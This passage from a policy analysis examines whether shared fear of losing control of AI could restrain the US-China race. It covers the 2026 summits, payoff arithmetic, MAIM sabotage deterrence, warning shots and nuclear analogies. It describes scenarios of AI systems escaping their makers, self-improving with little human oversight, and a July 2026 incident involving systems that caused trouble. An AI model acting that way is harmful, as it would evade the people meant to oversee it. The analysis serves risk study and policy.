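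Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, "at any rate in public". This claim is narrow, because China is clearly competing in AI more broadly. Mint reports that Chen called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and no Chinese official quoted in these reports proposes slowing down. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race persuades it that one has begun.

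### What the two governments agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House promised the talks would resume by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' official wording. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

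| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI in warfare | Bessent: no autonomy for "major military actions" | Foreign ministry: keep AI under human control, with no specific military limits |

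The two September texts are similar and differ most in what they call AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text did not use the term, and Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

The incident channel could matter more than the talks. If one country warned the other that a type of system had escaped, the second could avoid the same mistake. Such a warning would be a limited form of sharing safety research, and a government that counts the shared loss has a reason to give it. But announcing a channel is easy, and its value depends on whether either side would report an embarrassing accident to its main rival.

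The written and spoken records differ more over Shenzhen. The American claim comes from a television interview in which Bessent gave no details. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was broader than Bessent's version because it covered all AI, but vaguer because it did not mention weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contained no concrete limits on military systems.

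The "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Trump may have been describing an agreement that the Chinese side understood as a general wish.

Bessent's version goes beyond Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But nobody has explained what human involvement would mean. Centrum.cz asks whether one commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

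Even a precise and honest agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would be weak evidence that the two governments take misalignment risk into account. It would reduce the danger that a machine starts a war by mistake, but either country could keep it and still race to build superintelligence. Both would also give up little by signing, because most generals presumably want to approve major operations anyway. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Such a country would give up more by making the pledge, so its pledge would be stronger evidence that it takes the risk into account.

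Bessent made clear that the competition would continue, and told CNBC that human control of military operations had "nothing to do" with it. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

It is unclear whether the promised November talks took place. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) links to an 11 November report in which the Treasury secretary apparently announced the dialogue's launch. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the report needs confirmation from another source.

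By early December the American and Chinese armed forces were talking regularly about preventing accidents, and Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on accident prevention was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it. The article also lists the subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, which include nuclear risk and energy supplies but not AI.

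### How officials reason in private

There is little published evidence of how officials privately weigh misalignment risk against the value of winning an AI race, and some of the best-known claims are guesses. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, predict that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They base this on an analogy with the Cold War, not on interviews.

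The prediction is plausible, but if it proved correct, that would not mean officials ignore the danger. Suppose an official must choose between a certain win with some risk of catastrophe and a certain, safe win for the rival. If winning is worth 10 (V), a rival's win is a loss of 10 (L) and catastrophe is a loss of 90 (D), the official should accept a risk of up to 20%. If the alternative were that nobody built the system, the limit would be 10%. Raising L to 50 lifts the first limit to 60% and leaves the second at 10% (own arithmetic). A survey that asked officials how much risk they would accept in each case would separate their fear of the rival from their fear of the system.

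A war game, in which players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis, could test the same thing through decisions. Some teams of officials would hear that experts put the risk at 5%, and others would hear 25%. Half the teams in each group would also receive proof that the rival had stopped. If only the proof changed what teams did, they would be acting like a trapped government. If only the risk estimate changed what they did, doubt about the danger would be the better explanation. Because the players would know that nobody could die, they would probably act more boldly than they would in office.

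The most direct testimony available is an anecdote. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, now at GovAI, writes that during a trip to Washington, several people told her the United States should get further ahead of China and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She does not say how many people she asked or whether they were officials. Still, the anecdote suggests that some people in Washington accept that slowing down would be desirable, which is closer to feeling trapped than to doubting the danger.

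### Building a lead and spending it on safety

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. He also explains why Washington has restricted China's access to chips. Buchanan co-wrote a book on the subject, *The Bitter Struggle*, and his position shows that someone with experience of government can take both competition with China and the risk from AI itself seriously.

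The strategy fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a large enough lead makes pausing worthwhile even against a rival that races. A lead also gives a country time for safety research. If a country has spent two years on that research and still faces a 20% risk of losing control, then on Tan's learning curve six more months would cut the risk to about 13%, a full year to about 9%, and almost four years to 1% (own arithmetic). If D is nine times V, the country needs about ten months to reach the 10% break-even risk. The 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei estimates might just be enough, provided the country spent nearly all of it on safety research.

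The leading country must also be willing to use its lead to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that puts the risk below about 5% would keep racing even with a comfortable lead. The strategy therefore depends on the government taking the risk seriously enough to slow down, which American statements leave in doubt. GZERO Media's summary of the interview also raises the worry, shared by Katzke and Futerman, that America might undermine its own democracy in the process of winning the race.

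Qian doubts that the moment to slow down would ever arrive. She writes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. She thinks many are still reacting to the shock of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and fear that China holds some advantage that the benchmarks miss. She also thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If this anxiety determines how large a lead Americans want before slowing down, better benchmark results will not reassure them.

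The steps that widen the lead also have drawbacks that the strategy tends to leave out. Chip controls give Beijing a reason to see talk of safety as a way of holding China back, and Xi and Chen have both complained in those terms. Faster American development, including AI that improves its own successors, brings the dangerous systems closer. A government that meant to follow Buchanan's advice could name in advance the size of lead at which it would slow down. The policies Qian reviewed instead imply "the larger, the better", a rule under which it would never be time to slow down.

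## Judging whether shared fear of the risk steadies rivals

If a government slows down because it fears losing control of AI, its restraint achieves little unless its rival slows down too. The government needs to know whether the rival shares that fear and whether the rival knows the fear is mutual.

### Why being afraid is not enough

In the example where restraint means nobody builds, V and L are 10, D is 90 and the risk is 20%. A side does better to hold back if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will hold back too. Suppose American and Chinese officials both put the risk at 20%, and both assume a rival without this fear would build.

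At first each government knows only its own fear. American officials think there is a 30% chance that Chinese officials share their fear. They therefore put the chance that China holds back at no more than 30%, and the United States builds. Chinese officials reason the same way and build too, and each side thinks the other reckless.

Suppose that spies tell each government that the other is afraid, but neither learns that the other has such a report. American officials then know that China is afraid, but they think China sees only a 30% chance that the United States is. A frightened China that believed this would build. The United States therefore expects China to build and builds as well, just as it would have without the report.

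Restraint becomes possible when each government knows that the other understands the risk. American officials can then expect a frightened China to see that America is frightened too, and so to have a reason to hold back. Doubt could still arise if American officials suspected that the Chinese did not realize America knew of their fear. Game theorists use the term common knowledge only when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People usually reach it by learning something together. An email warning two colleagues about a faulty boiler creates common knowledge if each can see the other's address, while two private emails with the same text do not.

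Even when two governments' fears are common knowledge, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. Mutual racing is also stable in a coordination game, so each government could still race because it expects the other to.

This is why a public statement by two leaders can matter even when it contains no news. Before the September 2026 summit, The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* reported a suggestion by Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University that Trump and Xi could make room for a slowdown just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

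The two governments have probably not got that far. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom The Week also quotes, thinks Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat and worry more about a mass movement using it to topple the Communist Party. He also thinks Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, regard runaway self-improvement as a long way off. *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival suggests that some in the Party are more worried than Chan thought. But an American official can learn about Chinese fears from that article without Chinese officials knowing that he has.

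Either side could also pretend to be afraid. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argues that Beijing would be happy to see Washington scare America into slowing down. Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for slower development as fearmongering, and the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook. Amodei had paired the call with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A warning is poor evidence of fear when it comes with a request to keep the lead, even if the fear is real.

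Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival fears misalignment. If a frightened rival would issue a public warning 80% of the time and a cynical one 60% of the time, hearing the warning should raise that chance to only 36%. If the rival instead made a sacrifice that a frightened government would make half the time and a cynical one a tenth of the time, the chance should rise to 68% (own arithmetic).

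### Fear of the system raises the prize

People who come to believe that AI is dangerous usually come to believe that it is powerful too. A system able to escape its makers and overpower a state could also help them overpower their rivals if it stayed under control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) traces both possibilities to the same process, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their successors with little human oversight. The state that starts one might leap far ahead of its rivals or lose control of the result.

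Awareness can therefore work against itself. With D at 90, raising V from 10 to 30 lifts the break-even risk from 0.10 to 0.25. Imagine officials who think of advanced AI as a useful product with a small chance of disaster, and who then sit through a series of alarming briefings. The table shows what building alone is worth to them before and after, depending on what the briefings change (own arithmetic):

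| What officials believe | Break-even risk | Value of building alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before: q = 0.05, V = 10, D = 90 | 10% | 5 |
| Only the risk rises: q = 0.20 | 10% | −10 |
| The risk and the prize rise: q = 0.20, V = 30 | 25% | 6 |
| The risk, the prize and the catastrophe rise: q = 0.20, V = 30, D = 270 | 10% | −30 |

In the third row, sincere warnings have led the officials to think the risk is four times as high as before, yet their modest temptation to build has grown slightly. In the last row, officials who had pictured a bad software failure now picture extinction. Their estimate of how bad the catastrophe would be has grown as fast as their estimate of the prize, so they hold back if they trust their rival to do so.

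A campaigner who wants the warnings to produce restraint should therefore consider how they affect V as well as D. Talk of machines that could conquer the world raises both. Evidence that nobody yet knows how to control such machines raises q without changing the prize, so it seems the safer message.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which makes a mutual pause between rivals more plausible. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported that result.

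Polls like these show that many Americans are worried, but they provide little evidence about Chinese officials' views and none about whether either government knows what the other believes. They also don't measure how much people think winning the race is worth.

Some kinds of awareness encourage racing in Roussel and colleagues' model, where states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. If two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race put the cost of catastrophe, C, at 1 and uncertainty is 0.2, each would join a pause. If a breakthrough then raised C to 1.5 and cut uncertainty to 0.1, each would race whatever the other did, even though each fears catastrophe more (own arithmetic). Because of how the model's formulas treat uncertainty, the example best fits a breakthrough that makes small leads more decisive.

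Fear can also backfire at the individual level. Tan cites the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who argue that expecting extinction makes people more impatient and leads them to spend less on preventing it. Someone who doubts there will be a next decade has less reason to make sacrifices for it. Governments may not share individuals' impatience, though leaders who expect to leave office soon might.

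### What stopping the rival is worth

The discount on winning makes a contender's own dash less attractive. It has the opposite effect on the appeal of attacking somebody else's project.

In the example, a side that holds back while its rival builds gets −10 − 80q. If it could stop the rival's project, nobody would build and it would get 0. Stopping the rival is therefore worth 10 + 80q (own arithmetic):

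| Risk | Building alone | Stopping a rival that builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.20 | −10 | 26 |

As the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the main reason to stop the rival changes from preventing its victory to preventing a catastrophe. Even if the rival somehow proved that it would never misuse a victory, making L zero, stopping it would still be worth 18 at the higher risk. Reassurance about the rival's intentions cannot remove this motive, because the fear is that the rival will fail to carry them out.

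Attacks can fail, and they can start wars. Suppose that sabotage works half the time and that a war would be as bad as a catastrophe. At a misalignment risk of 0.05, a side that has paused would gain by attacking if the chance of war is below about 8%. At a risk of 0.20, that threshold rises to about 14% (own arithmetic). Two frightened governments could trust each other's good faith and still lack crisis stability, because fear would give each more reason to strike if it saw the other break the pause.

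A side that is already racing must also decide whether to continue after sabotaging its rival. At a risk of 0.20, each side gets −18 if both race. A side that stops its rival gets −10 if it continues alone and 0 if it then stops too. At a risk of 0.05, continuing alone is better than stopping (own arithmetic). A saboteur that thinks the risk is high therefore has reason to shut down its own project afterwards, while one that thinks the risk is low has reason to continue. The victim would probably struggle to tell which kind had attacked it.

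### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, builds a strategy on this motive. It argues that a state threatens its rivals' survival whether it controls a highly capable AI or loses control of one. States may therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to either result, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If each side expects its attempt at superintelligence to fail, neither has much reason to try.

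The risk of losing control strengthens their case. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower China as well as the United States, so it would be no better for China than American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a recursion would justifiably alarm even a state's allies, who have little to fear from its victory but share the danger if it loses control of the AI.

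The main objection is that AI projects lack the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. A rival may be unable to see dangerous progress, and a damaged data centre can reopen elsewhere. Sabotage could also provoke the war it was meant to avoid. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage would be a bluff.

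Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage does not require a surviving arsenal or a known attacker, because it happens before a rival succeeds, as in American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never specified what would bring a nuclear response. Finally, they say many of the dangers critics describe, such as a mistaken attack based on poor intelligence, come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

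The reply is convincing about retaliation but much less so about visibility. A state that plans to strike before its rival succeeds has to know when success is near. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side being able to see the other's projects and sabotage them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. David Abecassis, one of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, while they expect months to years. If a government had only days to act, it would be tempted to attack on unconfirmed reports.

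Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND point out another weakness in the threat of sabotage, which is that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the example, at a risk of 0.05, building alone is worth 5 and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage would succeed half the time and simply return the builder to zero, building is still worth 2.5, so the threat does not deter (own arithmetic). At a risk of 0.20, a builder that trusts its rival would stop without any threat. Sabotage adds most when it does the victim more harm than losing the project would, but attacks that harmful are the most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even an undeterred rival would have to spend money protecting itself, and that these efforts would reveal its intentions.

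The measures that would steady a MAIM regime also have drawbacks. Delaney suggests that governments that prefer MAIM should put data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and disrupt them without missiles. Lower security would make model weights easier to steal, the danger Anthropic gave as its reason for delaying its next model. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

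Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that Chinese sabotage or threats delay American AI by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. He notes that the steps are not quite independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce response. His figure is a considered guess, and it leaves a large chance that the threat fails or never comes.

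A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less far-fetched once fighting had begun.

Some researchers would rather reduce the motive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the example, if a country could withstand a rival's victory without harm, L would be zero, and stopping the rival at a risk of 0.20 would be worth 18 instead of 26. The country could reduce the remaining 18 only if its defences also worked against a system that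 nobody controlled. If they halved D to 45, stopping the rival would be worth 9 (own arithmetic).

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a serious but survivable AI accident that shows the danger to everyone. Tan's examples include an autonomous trading program that sets off a global financial crash, and a system that balances the electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. Some people expect such an accident to be a "Chernobyl moment" that brings governments together, a prediction Tan attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

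Tan disagrees. A warning shot would make both sides expect a larger D, the harm from a catastrophe, but D cancels out when the rival is certain to deploy, so the pressure to go first remains. If each side also thought its own systems were safer than its rival's, the larger D would increase the saviour premium and speed up the race. Tan therefore expects a warning shot to help only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, by imposing deposits or sharing the prize.

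The argument holds when each side is certain that the other will deploy, and an accident could weaken that certainty. Everyone sees a public disaster at the same time and can see that the others are watching, as with the openly copied email but not with a secret intelligence report. Tan's model leaves this possibility out because it assumes that the rival will deploy. If the model allows for doubt about that, the size of D matters again. With the earlier made-up figures and an L of zero, a contender that sees a 90% chance that its rival will deploy should deploy if D is 1,000 and wait if D is 10,000 (own arithmetic). An accident that raised D that far could change the decision even if trust stayed low, and the effect would be larger if the accident also brought trust.

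But rivals can draw other lessons from an accident. An AI system that breaks into a well-defended network is dangerous, but it could also be used as a weapon. The Indian Express's *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* presumes that both governments would value systems that find vulnerabilities or strengthen their own cyber operations. If the accident happens in one country's laboratory, officials in the other can conclude that their rival is careless, which raises the saviour premium and makes sabotage look more justified.

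The incidents of July 2026 provide a first, small test of whether shared fear steadies rivals. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The US and China then agreed on talks and an incident channel. According to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), the channel amounted for the time being to an open line between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts. Neither government limited how capable AI could become. On the morning of the summit's last day, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was.

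Tan's model would predict this result, but governments that saw no threat to humanity in the incidents could be expected to act the same way. The Indian Express blames poorly designed testing environments, and an official who accepts that diagnosis will ask for better ones. The July attack killed nobody and did limited damage, so it cannot show how governments would respond to a disaster. It is also impossible to observe what Washington and Beijing would have done in the autumn without the attack. The companies, whose own systems had caused the trouble, did pause some work, which fits the view that a private loss restrains people more readily than a shared one.

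The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum, but most countries with nuclear power kept it. An agreement to report accidents is the easiest kind to reach after a warning shot, because it takes little effort and does not require anyone to stop the risky activity.

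Yang thinks even an excellent hotline would cover only part of the problem. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states and are kept in known places, while AI models spread through online marketplaces to users everywhere. If the next accident begins with a small company using a freely available model, the officials on the hotline may learn of it only after many others have.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1945

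In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to plan an atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton. In *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalls their agreement that the bombs must never be made unless reliable calculations showed that they could not explode the air or the sea. Hans Bethe's calculations soon suggested that they could not.

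Compton's limit of three chances in a million comes from an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. Buck wrote that the calculated risk turned out slightly lower than the limit. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability and said the calculations had ruled the reaction out. Compton may therefore have settled on the number long afterwards, and it is weak evidence of what anyone decided at the time. Both men agree, though, that the project's leaders would not have accepted a substantial risk. Many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit (own arithmetic).

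The written record is less clear-cut than either recollection. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a technical report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. It found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, but ended by recommending further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a Nazi bomb no longer justified the hurry.

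This precedent shows scientists treating the risk of a shared catastrophe as a reason to stop, at least until they had checked it, though it doesn't show rivals steadying each other. If Speer's memoir is right, German leaders had a similar worry, but neither government knew what the other feared. The Americans carried on after their calculations removed the fear.

AI developers cannot yet calculate their risk the way physicists did in 1942, when they feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Even good physicists can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The risk of igniting the atmosphere also did not make the bomb a better weapon, whereas the abilities that would let an AI system escape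 are often the ones its developers want.

### Nuclear winter in the 1980s

In 1983 five American scientists, among them Carl Sagan, reported in *Science* that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and chill much of the Earth for months. A country that destroyed its enemy without being hit itself might still starve. The scientists presented the danger at a public conference in Washington that autumn and discussed it by satellite with Soviet colleagues in Moscow. Few shared dangers have come closer to being common knowledge among experts on both sides.

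Some evidence suggests that fear of nuclear winter reached leaders. Ronald Reagan brought it up in a newspaper interview in February 1985 and compared it with the volcanic "year without a summer". Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the scientists' models had been "a great stimulus" to act. In November 1985 the two leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and in 1987 they agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

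The timing casts doubt on how much the nuclear winter theory changed policy. Reagan had used almost the same words about nuclear war in April 1982, before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that climatic effects were possible but treated them as support for existing policies, including missile defence. The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), also describes the administration fitting the theory into its existing plans. Gorbachev had other reasons to cut weapons, above all a weak economy, and he was speaking long after the event, when a moral explanation made him look good.

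Suspicion also spread about nuclear winter. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed that the KGB had promoted the theory to weaken support for American missiles in Europe. His claim is unconfirmed, and American scientists had reached their results independently, but an official who wanted to ignore the warning could call it propaganda. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, published estimates of a much milder cooling, and the alarm faded.

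Shared fear of nuclear winter had a better chance of restraining rivals in the 1980s than shared fear of AI does now. Nuclear winter made a successful first strike less valuable as well as more dangerous, since the victor would be left with a frozen world, while alarming news about AI tends to make winning look more valuable. A government that feared nuclear winter could avoid causing it by not launching its missiles, and because both sides could retaliate, it had some confidence that the enemy would hold back too. A government that fears losing control of AI has to give up advances it wants, without comparable assurance that its rivals will do the same. Historians still disagree about whether fear changed policy even under the better conditions of the 1980s, so similar fear alone is unlikely to restrain an AI race.
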